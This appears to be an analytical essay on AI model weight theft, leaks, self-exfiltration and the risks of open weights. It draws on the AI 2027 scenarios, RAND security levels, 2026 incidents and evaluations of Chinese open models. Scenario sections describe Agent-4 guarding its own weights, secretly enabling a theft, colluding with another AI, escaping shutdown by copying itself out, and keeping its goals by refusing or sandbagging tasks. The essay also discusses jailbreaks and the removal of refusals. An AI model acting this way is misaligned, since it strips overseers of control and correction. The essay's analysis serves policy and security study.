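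| Centre for Future Generations, Take-off, first ending | About 2 months between American and Chinese releases | AIs mostly act in people's interests | Some superintelligent models are open | Great wealth, little human control |
| Centre for Future Generations, Take-off, second ending | The same | Most AIs are misaligned, in different ways | The same | AIs take over; people live in safe zones |
| Critch, production web | No single leader | Companies' AIs pursue production at people's expense | Many companies have similar software | Humans die out without a coup |
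| Kulveit and colleagues | No single leader needed | No AI has to be plotting | Wide adoption | People gradually lose their influence |

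## Is stealing model weights a safe way to end one company's lead?

A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's model, and someone who fears a single dominant AI might partly welcome that. Theodore Hall, a young physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, and said late in life that he had thought an American monopoly would be dangerous. But unlike a bomb, a stolen AI may have goals of its own and end up serving neither its developer nor the thief.

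### What follows the theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders must decide in mid-2026 when to steal OpenBrain's weights. They think their spies may manage it only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Stealing Agent-1 would speed up their research by nearly half. A later model would be worth more, but they might not be able to steal it. They wait, and take Agent-2 in February 2027. Any thief with a single chance has the same reason to wait for a more capable model, which will also do more harm if it turns out to be misaligned.

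OpenBrain detects the theft the same morning. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

Stealing Agent-2 gives DeepCent a one-time gain. It was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and Agent-2 is only about a month old when China takes it. But DeepCent has far fewer chips, and in August it is still working at half OpenBrain's pace. A company that starts level with the leader and moves at half its speed is three months behind after six months. DeepCent does slightly better and is two months behind in August, while its spies are still sending home OpenBrain's algorithms.

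OpenBrain becomes more secretive. Military and intelligence staff join its security team, and by May its employees need security clearances. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers, the last because they might become whistleblowers. By September, a misaligned AI, Agent-4, runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and guards its own weights, partly because the company is so afraid of Chinese infiltration and theft.

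That month the safety team asks to suspend Agent-4. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind". The committee hears the same argument in October and votes 6–4 to carry on. If DeepCent had been six months behind, OpenBrain could have paused for three months and still been ahead, but its lead is only two months.

A longer lead might not have changed the vote, since nobody had proof against Agent-4. But the theft gave the majority its best argument and didn't produce a trustworthy AI.

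### What a stolen copy adds

An exact copy has the same flaws as the original, so it can't serve as an independent check. AI 2027 describes Agent-2, the stolen model, as mostly aligned, though it tends to flatter people and repeat the company's line. The main problem comes later, when DeepCent's AI turns hostile after further training by a developer in a hurry. This suggests that theft could be useful if the leader had solved alignment, because the thief would get a safe model without the extra work of aligning one. But a foreign government would want the model to serve it instead of the original developer, so it would have to retrain the model, which could undo the work that made it safe.

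Stealing a model also doesn't get it to many of the people who need it for defence. American officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, which is only a little worse than that of the best human hackers. Thousands of copies could find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders could respond. After the theft in February, two governments can attack with it, but OpenBrain hasn't released it to the public, so hospitals and the people who maintain ordinary software still can't use it to find and fix their own flaws. Mozilla was able to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox because Anthropic chose to let it use an unreleased model.

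Theft also doesn't spread AI evenly among states. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 too, but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. Its spies do obtain algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use without a large AI project. A successful thief needs an excellent spy service and a great many chips, and few countries have both.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that anyone with the weights needs only the basic design and enough computing power to use the model without restrictions or monitoring. OpenBrain can cut off a customer who asks Agent-3-mini for help with a biological weapon, but it can't see the same request made to a stolen copy of Agent-2.

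### Theft, leak, escape and release

Weights can leave a developer in several ways, and the person or AI that makes the decision is different in each.

| Event | Who decides | Who gets the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | An outsider, sometimes with an employee's help | The thief | China takes Agent-2 |
| Leak | Someone with permission to use the weights | Usually anyone | Meta's LLaMA in 2023 |
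| Escape | The AI | Whoever controls the computers it reaches, perhaps unknowingly | Agent-4 copies itself out of DeepCent |
| Release | The developer | Anyone | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Distillation doesn't belong in the table because it doesn't involve stealing the weights. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

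The 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project shows how hard it can be to tell these events apart. China steals Agent-2 much as it does in AI 2027. In September 2027, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment and shut it down. Agent-4 could copy its own weights to outside computers, but it keeps this as a last resort because it would then have little computing power, no excuse if caught and no powerful ally. Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security, so it instead lets the next Chinese theft succeed and hides the evidence.

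The Chinese hackers don't know that they had help, and OpenBrain doesn't know that its model was stolen. DeepCent gives the stolen copy to its own AI to study, without realizing that the model used the theft to escape, and the two AIs secretly join forces.

This second theft lets DeepCent overtake the United States for the first time, as someone worried about a single leader might have hoped. But Agent-4 benefits most, since it now has an ally with a great deal of computing power. Washington responds by moving most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris, so the American side ends up more concentrated than before.

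In late October DeepCent also decides to stop using Agent-4. Before the shutdown is complete, Agent-4 copies itself to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud companies. On 5 November it arranges for its weights to be posted all over the internet. By the time American officials get them off the main sites, there are too many copies to recall.

Anyone can now download Agent-4, but they can't retrain it to suit themselves the way they could an ordinary open-weight model. Agent-4 has learned to keep its goals when trained further, and it can refuse tasks that don't serve them, or do them badly. Giving itself to everyone, including criminals, therefore poses little risk to it. Agent-4 also has no reason to take the precautions a developer could take before a planned release, such as testing the model, removing some dangerous knowledge or warning software makers.

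### How well do companies protect their weights?

RAND interviewed about thirty experts and defined five security levels, according to the attackers that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | 2 |
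| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought some of the measures it requires might take five years to develop. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the top ones. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best agencies' most important operations.

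One measure for the higher levels is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building. If a model's weights fill 3 terabytes and the connection can carry only 1 megabyte a second, copying them out takes about 35 days. The limit works equally well against a spy, a bribed employee and the AI itself. It doesn't protect training methods, which a researcher can explain in conversation.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of rules for reaching SL5, the top security level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their non-profit task force, which includes security staff from leading AI companies, plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 at least a year earlier.

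Companies don't publish their security levels, but in a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who led the work on the draft, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain very similar levels, with SL2 in early 2026 and SL3 by the middle of the year. If her estimate is right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model.

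### The incidents of 2026

On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device in one of its conference rooms. It fired an engineer, whom the FBI arrested on 9 October. The company said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting spoken communications (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). The trial is set for 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

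Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets home for the engineer's wife and baby, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. The defence says the member of the military is a relative by marriage. The engineer isn't charged with working for a government. Whatever the purpose was, a microphone in a meeting room can record plans and research ideas, but it can't copy a weights file of several terabytes.

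Later in October, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* report, says the agents reached salary details, meeting notes and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents hadn't reached the weights or code of its AI systems. It added that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before getting in through other companies' business software.

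Cathedral saw the result as a warning to all American companies, while Anthropic thought Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security. Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*, said the problem was real and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic's weights seem to have been much better protected than its office systems. Still, messages about unreleased models could help a rival decide which ideas to try, or a spy decide when to strike.

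The closest thing to an escape was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which came to light in July. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also got out of internal tests and hacked companies. Getting past the limits of a test is different from copying the weights out, because a developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's servers the way it can shut down a misbehaving model on its own.

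No company seems to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading closed model. RAND counted one definite leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to selected outsiders.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A victim might keep quiet or, like OpenBrain in the second scenario, never find out.

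### Does good security protect a monopoly?

If nobody can steal the leader's model, the leader may stay ahead longer. In AI 2027, the United States has caught the last spy and tightened its export controls by August 2027, and DeepCent's lag is more likely to grow than shrink. This is a drawback for Buterin, who regards a single dominant AI as the danger.

The strictest security also makes it harder to share a model. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to keep their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, where the companies' own researchers can use them but ordinary customers can't. They mean this for a company close to automating AI research, when its best model is worth more as a researcher than as a product. OpenBrain is in this position with Agent-4. A company could meet the whole standard and still become the single leader Buterin fears, with fewer outsiders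 able to see what it was doing.

Securing the weights may also provoke a rival that has no other way to catch up. In AI 2027, the doves in Beijing suggest another attempt to steal the weights, while the hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. China would also like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats show no interest. A second theft might seem less bad than a war over Taiwan.

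But weak security is an unreliable way to balance power, because the thief chooses which model to take and when, and the leader may respond by racing harder. Good security lets the developer, or a government that regulates it, decide who gets the model and on what terms. It also makes a pause less risky, because rivals can't steal the leader's best model in the meantime. They can still make progress of their own, so a long pause would need their agreement. Some of the measures that prevent theft would also help contain a misaligned AI, provided the AI isn't running them.

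A company has to divide its money and attention between security and speed. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams trying to improve protection without slowing development. It also notes that most of the leading Chinese models known to the public have open weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Security mostly affects who can use the unreleased American models.

### Sharing access without sharing the weights

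A developer can let others use a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. But this is hard to do safely with its best model. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. A developer might therefore sell access to a weaker model and keep the strongest one on an isolated network, as OpenBrain does when it sells Agent-3-mini.

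Governments can arrange this kind of access for their allies. In AI 2027 the White House does this late and reluctantly. In August 2027 it gives its closest intelligence partners, the Five Eyes countries, limited use of some isolated copies of Agent-3. In October these allies learn about Agent-4 from the newspapers and are furious that they had seen only glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders, along with Russia and China, then demand a pause.

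The American offer in the second scenario is much more generous. Countries that accept it get computing power and the use of Elara-3, along with a secure way to adapt the model to their own needs. The United States also opens its own datacentres to foreign inspectors. Its closest allies get votes on the most serious decisions, including any that might give America a decisive strategic advantage. These votes matter for the balance of power because they may let an ally stop a dangerous plan, which a country that only uses the AI, and can suddenly lose access to it, may be unable to do.

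The countries that refuse the offer have reason to. The offer doesn't guarantee them access to later and better models, and it comes only after Agent-4 has published itself, when they already have an alternative that nobody can switch off. An earlier offer with a lasting guarantee might have won over more of them.

Giving each ally a copy of the weights would remove the dependence, but every copy would need protection. If each of ten sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40 per cent. RAND instead recommends keeping all copies in a few closely watched places.

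A developer could also promise to publish each model's weights after a fixed delay, say a year. Followers would then know the furthest behind they could be, and wouldn't need spies to catch up to that point. A year-old model would still be useful at today's pace, but at AI 2027's pace, Agent-2 would come out in January 2028, a month after OpenBrain reaches superintelligence. Agent-2 would be far too weak to constrain OpenBrain, but it could break into any computer whose owner hadn't used the year to fix its security flaws.

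## Do open weights help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same file at the same time. Many people in AI safety oppose doing this, but Buterin thinks their "open source bad" attitude adds to the risk by making it easier for one developer to get far ahead. He still doesn't think openness justifies speeding up the most advanced AI.

Kokotajlo agrees with him about the attitude, even though he thinks attack generally beats defence where AI is concerned. When a commenter asked what could replace a single dominant AI, Kokotajlo said he wanted countries to govern advanced AI together, which he thought could work despite the attackers' advantage.

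Yonathan Arbel, another commenter, asked how people use open models in practice. Buterin and Kokotajlo would have a point if the models mostly helped defenders, but volunteers have produced many "uncensored" versions with the safeguards removed. Arbel also thought the next big advance might be a clever idea that needs little computing power, so that somebody could run the result on a small cloud service.

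### What changes when weights are public

A company trains its model to refuse harmful requests and adds filters and monitoring. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes little work. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's own open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests. The model ended up refusing almost none of them and kept its general abilities. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo the existing techniques. After one person removes the refusals, they can share the altered model with everyone else.

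Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that further training on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's refusals.

When a model's weights are open, as when they are stolen, the developer can't see what people do with the model or ban anyone. A company that hosts the model as a service could monitor some use, but an attacker doesn't have to use a host. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch.

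The safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can fix those, but the developer of an open model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

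### What defenders gain

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. A firm that relied entirely on OpenAI's models would have had to defend itself with models from the same developer as the attacking agents. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that fending off the attack took real effort.

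Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a company selling access to a closed model can't easily tell whether someone looking for flaws means to fix them or exploit them. If the company blocks too many requests, it also blocks defenders, whereas someone with the weights can examine malicious code without asking permission.

A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building, and adapt it to old software that no AI company cares about. The supplier can't withdraw or change the hospital's copy. Researchers can also study an open model's internals, which some work on detecting misaligned goals requires.

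Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Defenders can afford to test their systems much more often at those prices, but attackers pay the same prices.

Kapoor and colleagues also hope that open models will reduce society's dependence on a single system, because people can customise them in different ways. Tse and colleagues worry that if thousands of products are built on the same few open models, they will share any flaws in those models. Both can happen, since a hospital and a bank may customise the same model for different uses without removing a flaw it started with.

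### Harm compared with what?

An open model that explains how a disease spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia explains it just as well. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about *marginal risk*, the harm open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat and who would carry it out, how much of that harm already happens, and what already protects people against it. The analyst then asks what open models add, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found that six had left out at least part of the analysis.

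The answer can depend on what open weights are compared with. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious attacks a year with older tools, 130 if they could also trick closed models into helping, and 150 if they had open weights as well. Open weights then add 50 attacks compared with older tools alone, but only 20 compared with older tools and closed models together.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open weights to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these images much easier to produce, some of the models ran on an ordinary phone, and there were already victims.

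The judgement about software assumed that defenders would still have better tools than attackers and would invest in using them. By 2026 some defenders, such as Mozilla with Mythos, did have better tools, but many organisations were still slow to install updates. Kapoor and colleagues' analysis also left out AI takeover, so it can't settle the argument between Buterin and the people he criticises.

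Small additions also accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the number of attacks by 10 per cent, attacks would rise about 2.6-fold, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had changed little. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point and recommend looking at the total danger as well as what each release adds.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing power and a skilled technical team, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals. They then trained it further on biology, giving it a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles.

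The biology training partly worked. The altered model became very good at answering written questions, partly because it had stopped refusing them, but it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally did slightly worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's best open model with a browser.

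Training gpt-oss to hack achieved very little. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. gpt-oss usually failed because it managed its time badly or gave up too soon, and more hacking practice didn't fix that.

OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered model was below "High" in both fields. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

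OpenAI had an interest in that answer, but the test was much tougher than checking whether the unaltered model refused bad requests. It may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the rival open models the same training. The result applied to one model in mid-2025. OpenAI had already begun treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology that July, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the same level if progress continued.

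### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and removed documents about risky biology from the training data of some. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the total. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

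The filtered models did poorly on questions about risky biology and as well as unfiltered models on everything else. After 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, they still had much less knowledge of the filtered material than a model trained without the filter. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this further training as safeguards added after the original training.

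However, an attack of that size on such a small model takes less than a day on one H100 chip by the usual rule of thumb, so a well-funded attacker could run a much larger one. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested extra safeguards against this, but none withstood an attacker who combined further training with search.

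Mildly filtering a model's training data may have no effect on what it can do. OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still as good at biology as its general ability predicted. The remaining material may have been enough for it to learn the subject.

Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking, because a model can learn to write good software without data on handling dangerous pathogens, but it can hardly learn to write secure software without data on what makes software insecure.

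### How dangerous are the Chinese open models?

The American government's testers at CAISI found gaps in GLM-5.2's safeguards (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests they gave it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack, where CAISI didn't say that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so they may have been less useful than they looked.

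The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 got 17 steps into the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies. On 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, K3 never gained full control, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

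The reassuring part of that result soon went out of date. Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks without human help, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had in April. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too.

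Those percentages matter mostly for casual misuse. Once the weights of either company's model are public, a determined attacker can remove its safeguards, so its capabilities matter more than whether it refuses requests.

In Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, Ament and colleagues spent only about $1,000 on computing power to let a web page read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 identified which ones mattered and chose its own method of attack. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that the failed attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000, and that Mozilla closed the Firefox hole in its 27 October release after Epoch reported it.

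### Has anyone used open weights to do serious harm?

Fake sexual images are the clearest case of open weights helping attackers more than defenders. The evidence for larger disasters is thin so far. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that the world would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had given everyone a comparable model and more than a month later he saw little public sign that much had changed.

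A wave of critical software flaws then emerged in October, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous. He now expects an expensive period of adjustment and thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word. Nothing he describes shows that the attackers used open models. Reported flaws would also surge if defenders were searching harder.

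The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence about open models than it would be about closed ones. OpenAI can search its records for customers who asked for help with an attack, but nobody has such records for a model running in a criminal's own datacentre. A month is also a short time to plan a serious crime, carry it out and get caught.

There is even less evidence about biology. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major AI-enabled attack as a credible threat that has not yet happened. Two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite found that early language models gave would-be attackers little beyond what they could already find on the internet. Those models were far weaker than GLM-5.2, so the studies don't show that today's open models are harmless.

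According to Tse and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report 2026 accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Some of Tse's co-authors work for Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in the question. Even so, Tse and colleagues want developers to be more cautious before releasing weights than before launching a closed model, because developers can't correct a mistake after the weights are released.

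### Why the answer differs by field

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. If defenders can use a new ability as soon as a closed model has it, they have until an open model catches up to protect themselves. If they need longer, they are exposed until they finish. The preparation times in this table are illustrative.

| What defenders must do | Time needed | Exposed if the lag is 2 months | Exposed if it is 6 months | Exposed if it is 12 months |
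|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a browser that updates itself | 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace a hospital's outdated software | 9 months | 7 months | 3 months | 0 |
| Clean the air in public buildings | 5 years | 58 months | 54 months | 48 months |

A few extra months can determine whether the hospital is safe. Barry's estimate of the actual lag in hacking is close to the middle case. The browser is safe in every column, and open models may even help its developers, because one fix from them protects hundreds of millions of users.

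Delaying an open model's release by a few months barely helps defend against disease. Filters, tests and stockpiles of protective equipment take years to put in place, and a cure for one disease may not work on the next. If an open model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, waiting until the following year to release it would still leave people unprotected for four years. It would be better to leave that knowledge out of open models until buildings have the necessary filters.

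Data filtering would require nearly every developer to take part. If five developers each had a 90 per cent chance of filtering their data properly, the chance that all five would succeed would be 59 per cent, and one failure would make the knowledge available to everyone. Filtering could still gain time if the careless developer was usually well behind the others.

Fake images and propaganda pose a different problem, because no software update can make people immune to them. A company can add a hidden mark to everything its closed model produces, but anyone running an open model can remove the mark. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop image models from spreading, since people already have them. They would rather target websites that distribute the fake images and versions of the models made to produce them.

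### The same small lag causes both problems

Buterin wants the lag between the leading AI and open models to be short, so that defenders are never far behind a hostile leader. If an open model arrives three months after the leader's, a town has an AI nearly as good as OpenBrain's, but so does every criminal group that can afford to run it. For this reason, anyone worried about terrorists wants a long lag.

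Keeping a leader in check takes a few strong rivals, but the danger of misuse grows with everyone who has the model. If one holder in 100,000 would try to kill as many people as possible, ten companies and governments would almost certainly include no such holder, while a million people with the weights would include about ten. Those million people also wouldn't provide a million independent checks on OpenBrain, because they would all have copies of the same model.

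Hardware limits both the danger and the benefit of open weights. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, so few people can run the model at home. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But people can rent chips, and the attack on Firefox cost less than many laptops. One successful attack may need only a few days of computing, while matching OpenBrain's research would take a vast number of chips for months. A small budget is therefore more useful to an attacker than to somebody trying to counterbalance the leader.

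In late 2026 misuse looks like the larger concern. Several closed developers are within a few months of one another, so an open model adds little to the checks on whichever of them is ahead. It is more useful to countries that fear losing access to American models and to defenders whom the closed companies won't serve.

That would change if those developers merged, or if one of them pulled away and stopped selling its best AI. An open model might then be the strongest one outside the leader's control. It would help defenders most if the leader's AIs had not yet sped up research much, and if governments or companies with large datacentres ran it. Once progress became as fast as it does in AI 2027, a three-month-old model would be much weaker than the leader's, but it could still help a terrorist.

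People who expect an AI takeover may accept a lot of misuse to make takeover less likely. Suppose publishing a model raises the chance of an attack that kills 10 million people by 2 percentage points. That is 200,000 deaths on average. If publishing it also lowers the chance that a takeover kills all 8 billion people by a hundredth of a percentage point, it saves 800,000 lives on average. But nobody can measure a change that small, and publishing the model could raise the chance of takeover by the same amount if it made the leading companies race harder.

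## Can defenders be given new capabilities first?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can let defenders use the model first. This gives them what Helen Toner called an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was answering a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

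Toner thinks that would fail because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. At the sixfold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimated, training that needs $60 million of computing power today would need less than $300,000 worth in three years. Governments would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more developers appear, so society should also reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread.

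Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, and forecasters can warn people before the ability exists so they start preparing earlier. Much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or plan how to recover from a large cyberattack.

### Nine weeks for chosen defenders

The clearest trial so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000, including 400 of high or critical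 severity.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release.

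A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The first partners therefore had a nine-week head start over ordinary customers, and the newcomers had one week at most. The partners kept some advantage after that because the safeguards still limited what everyone else could do.

### What the restricted model added

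A head start is worth more if the restricted model is much better than publicly available models. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, distinguishes finding a flaw from building an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The testers who had judged the two models equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

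The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so the partners were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and only one was real. Earlier AI tools had apparently already found curl's other flaws. But Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

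In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

If Epoch is right, Anthropic mainly withheld a skill that attackers need, and defenders could have done much of their search for flaws with models already on sale. But building exploits also helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms.

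### When the window closed

Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Counting from April, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview in October or early November 2026. The window could be longer if Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend. If closed models would otherwise have reached its level only in November, and open-weight models stay six to seven months behind that trend, they would reach it in May or June 2027.

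| Basis for the estimate | Time after 7 April 2026 | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lag in hacking | 6 to 7 months | October to early November 2026 |
| Usual lag plus a seven-month jump | 13 to 14 months | May to early June 2027 |
| Anthropic's forecast in June that many other companies would have such models | 8 to 14 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Z.ai's actual release of GLM-5.3's weights | Just under 5 months | Around the end of August 2026 |

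Whether GLM-5.3 closed the window depends on the test. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, but GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index.

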